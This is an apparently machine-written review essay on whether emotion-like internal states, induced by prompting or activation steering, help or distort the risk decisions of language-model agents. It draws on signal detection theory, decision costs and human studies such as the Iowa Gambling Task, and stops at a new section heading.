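# Do affect-like internal states bias or improve the risk decisions of AI agents?

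## Affect-like states and the standards for judging a risky decision

An affect-like state is an internal condition of an AI model that corresponds to an emotion concept, such as fear or joy, and changes the model's behaviour. A model can be in such a state whether or not it feels anything. These states matter for risky decisions because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now also work as agents. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and some tools. The model picks an action, such as a search, a payment or a warning to an engineer, then the program carries it out and returns the result so the model can pick its next action. Some of these actions can turn out badly. Feelings sometimes help people make such choices and sometimes mislead them, and several research groups have asked whether anything comparable happens in an agent.

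In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) examines three studies that report functional versions of pleasure, pain or emotion in language models, meaning states that play the causal role of a feeling, whether or not they are conscious. Williams grants that the studies found real internal states, which can be positive or negative, vary in intensity and respond to the situations one would expect. But the same findings also fit a preference, a judgment that something is good or bad, a belief about someone else's emotion, or role-play, as when an actor keeps track of a character's pain without being in pain.

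That objection weakens claims about AI welfare more than claims about risk. If adding a "fear" direction makes an agent refuse good gambles, the refusal is real whichever of Williams's alternatives is correct. But a direction is named only for the material it came from, so researchers have to measure its effect on choices separately.

### Inducing the state

Emotion prompting puts emotional text, or an emotional role, into the model's input before it decides. A typical instruction, from *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), begins "Respond to the following question as if you are feeling [emotion]". *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) uses adverbs to set the emotion's strength, as in "pretend that you are highly feeling anger". Anyone who can type to a model can use this method. The drawback is that the prompt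 states the request openly, so the model may infer how a frightened person ought to choose and then choose that way.

Steering changes a model's internal activations while it runs, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. The activations are long lists of numbers. Each layer of the model produces one list for every token (a word or a piece of one), working from the previous layer's output. Steering adds another list of numbers, called an emotion vector, to these activations or subtracts it from them, and the later layers then compute from the altered activations.

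Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used Anthropic's method to compute vectors for 171 emotions in Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers and 4,608 activations per token in each layer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion and was not allowed to name it. Hollowell ran the stories through Gemma and averaged the activations from the fiftieth token of each story onward, by which point the emotional content is usually clear. An emotion's vector is the average over its own stories minus the average over all 171 emotions. The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as English prose, characters and a plot. A further step removes the main directions in which activations vary across emotionally neutral dialogues.

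Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, who steered fear in a model that judges photographs of earthquake-damaged buildings, compares fearful material with neutral material instead:

v = (average activations on fearful material) − (average activations on neutral material)

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activations before steering, h′ is the activations after it, and α is the strength. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, averaging (3, 1) on fearful images and (1, 2) on neutral ones. The fear vector is the difference, (2, −1). With α = 0.5, activations of (0, 4) become (1, 3.5). With α = −0.5, they become (−1, 4.5), which moves them away from fear.

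Steering strengths cannot be compared directly across studies that scale their vectors differently. In Zhou's study, α = 1 adds the average difference between fearful and neutral images. Tak and colleagues scale their vector to length one, then multiply it by a coefficient between 20 and 40 for one small Qwen model and between 80 and 100 for a larger one.

Steering a model too strongly degrades its text. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, steered a model between joy and anger, and three raters who did not know the condition all confirmed that the tone had shifted as intended. The joyful text stayed fluent, but the angry text became garbled profanity. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, measured this trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B. Prompts with examples produced the target emotion in 87.3%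 of open-ended texts, with a fluency of 4.6 out of 5. A strong steering vector in every layer produced it in 92.4%, but fluency fell to 2.4. A vector in only two middle layers produced it in 74.6%, with a fluency of 4.3. Prompting was dependable but hard to adjust finely. Steering allowed that adjustment, with some loss of text quality.

Steering can damage a model, so a steered agent may decide badly for reasons unrelated to emotion. The usual check is to add a random vector of the same length and see whether the decisions change just as much. Some steering experiments also don't measure decisions. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering moved all nine models tested in the expected direction, but it measured how active the target emotion became inside each model and included no decision tasks.

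### Valence, arousal and the source of the feeling

Psychologists describe emotions along two main dimensions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. For example, contentment is pleasant and calm, while terror is unpleasant and highly activated.

Valence appears fairly reliably in models. When Hollowell looked for the direction along which the 171 vectors differ most, positions along it correlated with human valence ratings at r = 0.72. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller open models. The evidence for arousal is weaker. Hollowell obtained r = 0.67, but only with the full set of emotions and only in late layers, and so did not count it as replicated. Van der Ben and colleagues found a peak of 0.45 when one model had written the stories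 and no more than 0.21 when the other had. A claim that an emotion changes an agent's choices through its arousal therefore has less support than the same claim about valence.

Even a perfect measurement of valence and arousal would not always show whether a state encourages or discourages risk-taking. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, but the psychological studies that Zhou and Tak et al. draw on associate fear with avoiding risk and anger with seeking it.

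Feelings also differ in their source. Integral affect comes from the option or situation being judged, while incidental affect carries over from something unrelated. For an agent that reviews loan applications, alarm at a forged signature in the file would be integral, and alarm left over from an abusive message an hour earlier would be incidental. Integral affect can carry information about the choice, but incidental affect carries none, so it can help only by luck or because someone chose it to offset a known fault.

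Steering with a fixed vector produces an incidental state, because it gives every option the same push. Integral states have to arise without steering, and there are signs that they do. Williams describes a test in which a user told Claude what dose of a painkiller they had taken. As the reported dose rose from safe to dangerous, Claude's emotion activations moved along the valence axis. *Emotion2Skill* (2026) treats such activations as a readout of an agent's decision state and uses them to select the agent's next skill. In simulated shopping and household tasks, it got better overall results than seven other methods. The method needs access to the activations, which a text-only interface does not provide.

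### Risk, ambiguity, caution and impulsivity

A decision involves risk when the agent knows the probabilities and ambiguity when it does not. For example, drawing a ball from a bag of 50 red and 50 black balls involves risk, but if the bag holds 100 balls in an unknown mix, the draw involves ambiguity. An agent can be comfortable with the known bag and still avoid the unknown one, so attitudes toward risk and ambiguity need separate tests.

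Choices between gambles with known odds show a person's risk attitude. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, give the example of $50 for certain against an even chance of $25 or $75. Both options average $50, so someone who prefers the certain $50 is risk averse and someone who prefers the gamble is risk seeking.

Caution, in the strict sense, is how much evidence an agent demands before it commits to a choice. Impulsivity is acting with too little deliberation or exploration. Both differ from a willingness to gamble. A shopping agent that buys the first kettle it sees is impulsive even if the kettle is a reliable model with a money-back guarantee. An agent that reads two hundred reviews and then orders a prototype from an unknown start-up is both cautious and risk seeking. Fear could plausibly make an agent choose sure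 things, ask for more evidence, or take the first escape available, and an experiment that records only the final choice may not distinguish these effects.

### What "bias" and "improve" can mean

The simplest standard is expected value, the average of an option's possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Tak and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between a guaranteed $5 and a 10% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $10 on average (0.10 × $100), so an agent that takes the guaranteed $5 gives up $5 of expected value. By this standard, any affect-like state that shifts choices toward the option with the higher expected value improves decisions, and any that shifts them away is a bias.

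Economists also use a more permissive standard, which asks only whether an agent's preferences hang together. Tak and colleagues test four axioms of rational choice:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in its ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
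- Independence: its preference between A and B survives when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third option.

An agent that obeys all four axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which need not be money. Suppose the utility of a sum is its square root. An even chance of $100 or nothing then has an expected utility of 5, and a certain $30 has a utility of about 5.5. The agent takes the $30 every time and gives up $20 on average, but it breaks no axiom. If fear makes an agent start choosing this way, the agent is biased by the standard of expected value, but under the axioms it has only changed from one consistent set of preferences to another. Some accounts of human emotion hold that feelings can make preferences inconsistent, and others that feelings can shift preferences while leaving them consistent. Tak and colleagues found modest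 drops in axiom compliance in emotional models, which suggests some inconsistency.

Long-run payoff is a separate standard because the effects of choices accumulate. A bet that triples the stake half the time and loses it otherwise returns $1.50 per dollar on average, but an agent that stakes everything on it ten times in a row has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of going broke. When the odds are unknown, trying an unpromising option gives up some payoff now but may increase it later. An agent that becomes fearful after one early loss may never return to the option with the highest payoff over a hundred rounds. The somatic marker hypothesis, the best-known argument that feelings help people decide, concerns long-run payoffs.

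The last standard applies to agents that must say whether something is dangerous. An agent meets it if its balance of missed dangers and false alarms reflects how harmful each is stated to be. Few people, for example, would consider a missed gas leak and a needless evacuation equally bad.

### Telling better judgment from a greater readiness to warn

Consider an agent that inspects cases and calls each one dangerous or safe. Its hit rate, H, is the share of dangerous cases that it calls dangerous. Its false-alarm rate, F, is the share of safe cases that it calls dangerous. Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, turns these two rates into two other quantities. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the standard formulas:

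d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.80) = 0.84. Discrimination, d′, measures how well the agent separates dangerous cases from safe ones. The decision criterion, c, measures how much evidence the agent requires before it calls a case dangerous, so an agent with a lower c raises the alarm more readily. The formulas assume that evidence from dangerous cases and evidence from safe cases follow bell curves of equal width.

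A hypothetical agent with H = 0.80 and F = 0.20 has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and a c of 0. If something lowers the criterion to −0.5 without changing the evidence, the hit rate rises to 0.91 and the false-alarm rate to 0.37, but d′ stays at 1.68. A report that gave only the hit rate would show a clear improvement, although the agent is no better at telling dangerous cases from safe ones. Zhou stresses the same point about recall, another name for the hit rate: when a test set contains many dangerous cases, simply flagging more readily can raise accuracy too.

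Affect can instead change discrimination. *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion* reports that, in human volunteers, the threat of an electric shock raised discrimination (d′) from 1.55 to 1.66 with no detectable change in the criterion. The concept of fear alone isn't enough to predict whether d′ or the criterion will change, so studies of agents need to report both.

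The word "conservative" is confusing here because in signal detection it describes a high criterion. A building inspector who rarely declares a building unsafe is conservative in this sense, though most people would call that inspector reckless.

### When more fear helps and when it harms

Whether a lower criterion is good or bad depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a miss does 9 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. If a case has probability p of being dangerous, staying silent does 9p units of harm on average and warning does 1 − p. Warning is better when 9p exceeds 1 − p, that is, when p is above 0.1. The general rule, which *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits to Elkan, sets the threshold at the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two harms. The same rule lets us infer from a person's threshold how they weigh the two errors.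 Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, note that a doctor who orders a biopsy at a 10% risk of aggressive prostate cancer is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

Suppose adding the same amount of fear to two agents makes each begin to warn at one third of the odds of danger it required before.

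Fear lowers an agent's warning threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. At p = 0.3, the agent now warns instead of staying silent, which reduces its expected loss from 2.7 to 0.7. Warning is the better choice at every probability between the two thresholds, so the fear improves the agent's decisions.

Added fear lowers the warning threshold of an agent that already warned at 0.05 to about 0.017. At p = 0.03, the agent now issues a warning with an expected loss of 0.97, when silence would have had an expected loss of 0.27. The agent already warned too readily, because a threshold of 0.05 suits a miss that is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and here a miss is nine times as bad. Reducing its fear would have improved its decisions, but adding fear makes them worse.

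The frequency of danger also matters. It is already included in the probability p but not in the criterion c. The table gives the total loss over 1,000 cases for the earlier agent with d′ = 1.68, where a miss still counts as 9 and a false alarm as 1.

| Dangerous cases in 1,000 | Cost at c = 0 | Cost at c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 588 |
| 10 | 216 | 371 |

The same shift reduces the loss by about 40% when half the cases are dangerous, but increases it by about 70% when one in a hundred is. The criterion that minimizes the loss is near −1.3 in the first row and near +1.4 in the second.

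Bias, on this standard, is distance from the best criterion for the situation, so c = 0 is not necessarily unbiased. Locke and Robinson show this with people who listened for high and low tones and earned four times as much for correctly identifying a high tone as for a low one. The best criterion was −0.4, a lean towards answering "high". Volunteers without symptoms averaged −0.13, and those with anxiety or low mood averaged 0.05, although the two groups told the tones apart almost equally well (d′ of 3.6 and 3.5). The group with symptoms was more biased because its average was further from −0.4, even though it was closer to zero.

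All of this assumes that the agent's probability estimates are accurate. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) cautions that fixed cost thresholds become unreliable when the estimates are badly calibrated, for instance when cases rated at 10% turn out dangerous far more or less often than that. Fear might well change the estimates themselves. If an agent warns at an estimated probability of 0.1 and has started rating cases with a true probability of 0.04 as 0.12, it will give the same warnings as an agent that has lowered its threshold enough to include those cases. Hits and false alarms alone cannot distinguish the two agents, but the overestimating agent needs better probabilities, while the other needs a threshold that fits the costs.

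## Evidence from human decisions: feelings as guide and as distortion

Researchers studying affect-like states in AI agents take most of their hypotheses and several of their tasks from experiments on people. The best-known line of these experiments began with patients who lost some of their emotional responses after brain damage and then started making ruinous choices.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

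The patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. The neurologist Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, reports that their IQ, memory, language and attention stayed normal. They could still solve standard logic problems and knew the ordinary rules of social life. But they had trouble planning a working day and choosing suitable friends, and their decisions often lost them money and standing. They also showed little emotion in situations that would normally call for it. Nothing else seemed to be wrong with them, so Damasio suspected that the missing emotion was part of the cause.

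His group checked this by measuring skin conductance, which rises slightly when a person sweats and so gives a simple measure of bodily arousal. The patients responded normally to a loud noise, which showed that their bodies could still react. But they showed no response to pictures of mutilated bodies or social catastrophes, while healthy people and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes did.

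A somatic marker is a bodily or emotional signal, learned from past outcomes, that steers a person towards or away from an option. Damasio's account of how markers work has roughly five steps:

1. A person makes a choice that turns out well or badly, and the outcome produces an emotional response in the body.
2. The ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that kind of bodily state. It stores only the link, because the brain can produce the state again when needed.
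3. A similar situation comes up. The person recalls the relevant facts and imagines what each option might lead to, and the stored link brings back the bodily state at about the same time.
4. The state marks the imagined outcome as good or bad. If the person notices it, it works as an alarm or an incentive. If not, it still biases the choice.
5. The person quickly drops some options and reasons about the rest.

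Someone who once lost money to a charming business partner, for example, might feel uneasy on meeting another and turn down a deal before looking at the accounts. Markers narrow the options to a manageable number, which the person can then reason about. Without markers, Damasio argues, all the options look about equally good. The person then has to work through them by logic alone, which is slow and may leave out what past experience taught.

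Step 3 does not always need the body. Damasio allows for an "as if" loop, in which the brain areas that monitor the body represent a racing heart, for example, although the heart rate has not changed. He thinks people may use this shortcut more often than the full bodily loop. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, rejects an important role for bodily responses in emotion and decisions. On Damasio's account, the brain evaluates a reward or punishment before the body responds, so the decision may not need to wait for the body. This objection matters less for an artificial agent, which has no body. The part of the account that applies to a machine is a stored evaluation, learned from outcomes and retrieved when a similar option appears.

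### The Iowa Gambling Task

Standard tests did not detect the patients' problem, so in 1994 Damasio, Antoine Bechara and two colleagues introduced a card game that did. The player gets a $2,000 loan of play money and sits in front of four decks. The player turns over one card at a time from any deck, trying to make as much profit as possible, and does not know in advance that the game stops after 100 cards. Every card pays a fixed amount, and some also carry a penalty, which the player learns of only after turning the card.

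| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties in ten cards | Total penalty in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay twice as much per card as C and D, but they lose $25 a card on average, while C and D gain $25. Drawing only from A and B would use up the whole loan in 80 cards, while a player who drew only from C and D would finish $2,500 ahead. Players do not know the odds, so they begin under ambiguity and have to learn from wins and losses. They can't easily work out the totals either. Even healthy people with superior memory and IQ, whom Damasio's group asked to keep track of the penalties aloud, could not give the net result for each deck.

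The researchers compared 44 healthy adults with six patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage. The healthy players tried all four decks, gradually moved towards C and D, and settled on them about halfway through. The patients kept drawing mostly from A and B, lost the entire loan and had to borrow more.

Damasio preferred the explanation that the patients could imagine future outcomes but had no markers showing which ones to avoid. He thought it unlikely that they were unusually attracted by rewards or unusually indifferent to punishments, because they still chose badly when the game was changed to put the punishment first.

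Skin conductance measurements seemed to support him. As the game went on, healthy players began to show strong, growing responses in the four seconds or so before they drew from a bad deck, but nothing comparable before they drew from a good one. The patients never developed these anticipatory responses, although they responded normally when they lost money.

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) interrupted the game after 20 cards and every ten cards after that to ask players what they knew and how they felt about it. They concluded that before healthy players knew which decks were good, they had already begun to choose well and to sweat when about to choose badly. Some patients could correctly say which decks were bad but still drew from them. The researchers inferred that without unconscious biases, knowing the right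 strategy may not be enough to make a person follow it.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players had known more than those open questions brought out. People may not mention a hunch that they still consider tentative, and some say little in answer to any broad question. Maia and McClelland had 20 students play with the original questions and another 20 with a detailed questionnaire. The questionnaire asked students to rate each deck, to name the one they would pick if they had to stay with it, and to estimate its wins and losses. From the estimates, Maia and McClelland calculated what each student should expect from a card:

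expected result = win per card − (losses expected in ten cards ÷ 10) × average loss

A student who thought that deck A paid $100 a card and took away $250 on half the cards would expect to lose $25 a card (100 − 0.5 × 250 = −25), which is the deck's actual average.

Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice to one from either of the two decks with the best average for that player so far. Early in the game, the $100 decks have the better averages because their big losses come later, so a player who prefers them at that stage is following the evidence.

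At every check, most students could identify one of the best decks, and they did so more reliably than they chose it. Nearly all the students who chose well also gave estimates that would have justified the choice. The exceptions were a few early choices that were probably lucky and two students, one who played at random through most of the game and one who gave no accurate figures but explained the choice sensibly in words. Using the original questions, Maia and McClelland reproduced the statistically significant findings from 1997. They add that the 1997 data for the most striking claim, that people chose well without any conscious knowledge, were never statistically significant.

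The skin responses could also be a reaction to variable payoffs, since the bad decks in the original game have the more variable payoffs. Maia and McClelland cite a 2002 experiment in which Tomb and colleagues made the good decks more variable instead. Players then showed stronger skin responses before drawing from the good decks, and still drew from them more. Damasio's group answered that the responses might reflect bad feelings in the original game and good ones in the modified game. That is possible, but then a skin response alone does not indicate whether to take the card, and the group had not identified a second bodily signal that does.

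The patients may simply have had trouble changing their choices when the results changed. Deck B pays out nine times in a row before it takes $1,250, so players learn to like it before they see the loss. In experiments by Fellows and Farah, patients with ventromedial damage learned a simple rule normally but did badly once the rule reversed. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, the patients played about as well as healthy people. In a similar experiment by Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes could say that the rule had changed but kept following the old one.

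*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports that defenders of the hypothesis answer some of the criticism by pointing to other kinds of supporting evidence and by arguing that critics seem to assume that markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning. Damasio assumed neither. He wrote in 1996 that markers can be conscious, so a player who knows that deck B is bad may also have a bad feeling about it that helps them choose. Maia and McClelland themselves accept that players who can report the right strategy did not necessarily use that knowledge to choose. The report and the choice could both draw on the same memories.

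The 1997 claim that feelings come before knowledge therefore now has little support. The more modest claim that an emotional signal learned from outcomes can help people choose is still plausible. But the Iowa Gambling Task alone can't establish it, because good memory and reasoning would produce the same pattern of choices. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which IQ often predicted performance on the task better than emotional intelligence did.

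Mood may also affect how much people rely on such signals. Ho and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which De Vries and colleagues put people in a happy or sad mood before the game. Happy players tended to rely on their gut feelings and their gains rose sharply early on, while sad players deliberated more and their gains rose gradually. The mood came from outside the game, so it carried no information about the decks, but a happy mood could still help if it made players act sooner on what they had begun to learn. Acting sooner would presumably hurt in a game whose early cards are misleading, as deck B's are in the original order.

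### The affect heuristic and risk-as-feelings

Markers attach to particular options through experience. Paul Slovic, Melissa Finucane and their colleagues studied a broader tendency they called the affect heuristic, in which people often judge how risky and how useful a thing is by how good or bad it makes them feel.

Their evidence starts from a pattern in how people judge technologies such as nuclear power and pesticides. People who think a technology has large benefits tend to think its risks are small, and vice versa. This is odd because actual risks and benefits more often go together, since few people would keep using something both dangerous and useless. A general liking or dislike would explain the pattern, because liking a technology would make its benefits seem larger and its risks smaller, and disliking it would do the opposite.

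Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson tested this explanation in 2000. If people rely on feeling when they have no time to think, time pressure should strengthen the inverse link between judged risk and judged benefit, and it did. In a second experiment, volunteers read a passage about either risk or benefit, for example that the benefits of nuclear power are high. Their judgment of the other tended to shift too, so that reading about a large benefit made the risk seem smaller, although the passage contained no information about risk.

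The heuristic distorts a decision by counting one feeling twice. Suppose an investment would bring in $100 and has a 10% chance of losing $500. It is worth 100 − 0.10 × 500 = $50 on average. An investor who likes the company might estimate the gain at $120 and the chance of loss at 5%, which makes the investment seem worth 120 − 0.05 × 500 = $95. Each error is fairly small, but both raise the value, and together they nearly double it. The liking may be a reasonable summary of experience if it comes from years of good results with similar companies, but if it comes from the company's logo, the extra $45 is an error.

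In the 2001 paper *Risk as Feelings*, George Loewenstein, Elke Weber, Christopher Hsee and Ned Welch argued that feelings can also override a person's own estimate of a risk. They distinguished anticipated emotions from anticipatory ones. Anticipated emotions are those a person expects to have later, such as regret at losing a bet, and a careful decision-maker can weigh them like any other consequence. Anticipatory emotions, such as dread, arise at the moment of choosing and depend much more on how vivid and near a danger is than on how probable it is. For example, a traveller may be frightened enough of flying to drive instead, even while knowing that the flight is safer.

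This would explain why people overpay to avoid dreadful but very unlikely events. Suppose an accident would cost $10,000. Protection is worth $100 on average if the chance of the accident is 1%, but only $1 if the chance is 0.01%. Someone who dreads the accident about equally in both cases will be willing to pay similar amounts for protection, and in at least one case that amount will be far from what the protection is worth.

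Risk-as-feelings, however, makes rather loose predictions. Bennett, Fulton and Forbes (2024) note in *Chasing emotional losses* that it allows a good mood to either raise or lower risk-taking, depending on which mental process the mood is supposed to change. Other theories make more definite predictions, but they disagree. The affect infusion model implies that happier people take more risks, while the mood maintenance hypothesis implies that they take fewer, to protect their good mood.

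### Fear and anger

Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued in 2001 that an emotion's effect on risk judgments depends on the view of the situation that comes with it, not on how pleasant it is. Fear and anger are alike in valence and arousal, but frightened people feel uncertain about what will happen and unable to control it, while angry people feel certain and in control. Lerner and Keltner proposed that people carry these views over into later, unrelated judgments, so fear should make them more pessimistic and cautious, and anger more optimistic and willing to take risks. Their results fitted the proposal, and angry people's estimates of risk resembled those of happy people more than those of frightened people.

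The difference also appeared with real stakes. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) cites an experiment by Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez in which angry volunteers took more risks on a gambling task than frightened ones. But the same team also used a game in which players could get the safe payout only by not cooperating with someone else. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) describes this as a social risk and lists the team's work among the few studies in which fear went with more risk-taking. If taking the safe payout means falling out with someone, a frightened person has two dangers to consider, and it isn't obvious which one fear should make them avoid.

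### When feelings cost money

In the Iowa Gambling Task, emotion and profit seemed to go together. *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) looked for a case where emotion would reduce profit. Damasio had described a patient with ventromedial prefrontal damage driving on an icy road. Other drivers braked in panic and skidded. The patient remembered that braking was a mistake, felt no fear, and drove across safely.

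Shiv and colleagues gave each player $20 to play with and paid out whatever remained at the end as a gift certificate. In each of 20 rounds, the player either kept a dollar or invested it on a coin toss. A player who invested lost the dollar on heads and received $2.50 on tails. An invested dollar returned $1.25 on average, so investing every time was the most profitable policy. It was also fairly safe, because eight wins were enough to finish with at least the original $20, and the chance of fewer than eight is about 13%.

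Fifteen patients had damage to brain areas involved in emotion: eight in the orbitofrontal cortex (which overlaps with the region in Damasio's studies), four in areas that register the state of the body, and three in the amygdala. The comparison groups were 19 healthy people and seven patients with damage to other areas.

| Group | Rounds invested | Invested after a loss | Invested after a win | Average final sum |
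|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with damage to emotion areas | 83.7% | 85.2% | 84.0% | $25.70 |
| Healthy people | 57.6% | 40.5% | 61.7% | $22.80 |
| Patients with other brain damage | 60.7% | 37.1% | 75.0% | $20.07 |

All three groups invested often at first. The patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion kept doing so, while the other two groups invested less as the game went on.

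The final sums exaggerate the difference between the groups because they include luck. Each invested dollar adds 25 cents on average, so with average luck, the groups' investment rates would have produced about $24.20 for patients with damage to emotion areas, $22.90 for healthy people and $23.00 for patients with other damage. The first group was somewhat lucky, and the patients with other damage were decidedly unlucky. By investing less often, healthy people gave up about $1.30 on average compared with the first group, less than half the $2.90 gap in actual earnings. The investment rates, which differ a great deal, are better evidence than the final sums.

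One coin toss doesn't affect the next, so a player with a steady dislike of risk would invest equally often after wins and losses. Healthy players invested in 62% of rounds after a win but only 41% after a loss, which a steady dislike of risk can't easily explain. The patients with damage to emotion areas hardly changed how often they invested after a loss.

All of these patients had also done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, so the same people chose worse than others in one game and better in the other. The structure of the two games suggests why. A loss in the card game gives information about the deck, and a player who then avoids that deck will end up with more money. Since a loss in the coin game reveals nothing about the next toss, declining to bet after one costs the player 25 cents a round on average.

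Shiv and colleagues offer another possible reason. The odds are unknown in the card game and known in the coin game, so emotion might help under ambiguity and interfere under risk. A game with hidden odds that never differ between options, or one with stated odds that depend on the last outcome, could distinguish between the two explanations. The study was small, and brain damage can affect more than emotion. Two of the three amygdala patients had severe memory problems, although leaving out their data did not change the results.

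### How large the effects of unrelated feelings are

The coin-toss players were reacting to the game itself. Many experiments on fear and anger instead induce incidental affect, for example with a film or a memory. Recent evidence suggests that this affect influences risk-taking less than the early studies implied, and the effect may be close to zero.

Wake and colleagues combined 136 results from 68 samples, with 9,544 people. On average, more fear went with less risk-taking or higher estimates of risk, at a correlation of 0.22, and 127 of the results pointed in that direction. But some of the studies compared people by how anxious they were in general, so the average doesn't isolate the effect of fear. The average correlation was 0.33 for people with diagnosed anxiety disorders and 0.15 in experiments that made people afraid. If risk-taking follows a bell curve among both frightened and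 calm people, a correlation of 0.15 means that a randomly chosen frightened person takes less risk than a randomly chosen calm one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The results also varied far more than chance would produce, from a correlation of −0.52, where fear went with much more risk-taking, to one of 0.84. The average was 0.31 in decision tasks that paid out money or other tangible rewards and 0.14 in those that did not. Studies that produced more intense fear did not find larger effects, although they should have if fear simply pushes people away from risk. The average effect was slightly smaller when the comparison group was angry than when it was calm, but the difference was not statistically significant. This fits poorly with Lerner and Keltner, because if anger makes people bolder, a frightened group should differ more from an angry group than from a calm one.

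A much larger experiment has since found that none of the emotions it tested detectably changed risk-taking. In *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking*, Dong, Dreber and colleagues (2026) recruited 7,000 people online and published a detailed analysis plan beforehand. Some participants watched film clips meant to make them calm, happy, afraid, sad, or a mixture of sad, angry and disgusted, and then made choices about risk for real money. Others made the choices without seeing a clip. A separate group rated the clips and confirmed that they produced strong emotions of the intended kind. If the participants were split about evenly, each group had around a thousand people, easily enough to detect an effect as large as the average in Wake and colleagues' experiments. The result is strong evidence against an effect of incidental fear on risk-taking. It is weaker evidence about anger, because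 the only clips that produced anger also produced sadness and disgust.

Smaller studies have had the same result. In *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* (2021), induced fear and anger had no overall effect on people's preference for risk or their estimates of it. *Relief from incidental fear evokes exuberant risk taking* (2019) reports no clear sign that people gambled less while expecting an electric shock. They did take more risks once the threat had passed, so measuring risk-taking a minute too late could show an increase instead of the expected decrease.

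Masters et al. (2025), in *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, found that emotions carried over into later decisions. The effect was stronger when the odds were unknown, and only men showed it. Mood could plausibly matter more in that case because people have to guess the odds, but Wake and colleagues found no significant difference between tasks with known and unknown odds. When Masters et al. compared people's reported emotions with their choices, the results also cast doubt on some of the links that earlier researchers had drawn between particular emotions and risk-taking.

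Feelings that arise during a gambling session may affect risk-taking differently again. Bennett and colleagues had 329 people in one experiment and 524 in another choose between cards with stated payoffs and probabilities, and asked them 56 times how happy they were. Unhappier players took more risks than happier ones, and the same player tended to take more risks at unhappier moments. Bennett and colleagues suggest that unhappy players were going for big wins to cheer themselves up. They controlled for the effect of the previous outcome but did not assign moods at random, so something else could have caused both the mood and the gambling. The finding still counts against a simple rule that bad feelings make people cautious.

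### Predictions for an artificial agent

A signal that an agent has learned from the outcomes of its own past choices should raise its long-run payoff whenever similar choices keep leading to similar outcomes, as they do in the Iowa Gambling Task. The benefit should be largest for an agent that cannot remember or analyse everything that has happened to it. Researchers have also had language models play the task. These models can keep a complete record of the cards in their input and calculate each deck's average, so they may need such a signal less than a person does.

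The same signal should do harm when past outcomes are uninformative, as in the coin game. Removing it from an agent should therefore lower its earnings with the cards and raise them with the coin. An experiment with only one of these games could make the signal look purely helpful or purely harmful. It would also be useful to train the signal on shuffled outcomes, so that each option is paired with another option's history. If the agent still does better than it would with no signal, the signal is probably just making it more cautious in general, and caution raises earnings in that task.

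Affect-like states should also cause errors when circumstances change. An agent that learned to trust a supplier through fifty good deliveries may go on trusting it after it is sold, even while correctly reporting that the new owners are unreliable. The patients who could describe a reversed rule but still followed the old one show that people can fail to act on what they know.

Incidental affect, such as the alarm left by an abusive message, should mostly distort an agent's choices or have no effect on them. Under Lerner and Keltner's theory, fear should make the agent more cautious and anger should make it bolder, but a language model could reproduce that pattern just because frightened characters in its training text are often timid and angry ones reckless. The size of the effect is one way to check for this. In people, unrelated fear shifts risk-taking slightly at most, so an agent that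 takes half as many gambles when told to feel afraid is behaving much more like a frightened character in a story than like the people who watched frightening film clips in experiments.

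## Stated feelings and hidden valence as guides to model choices

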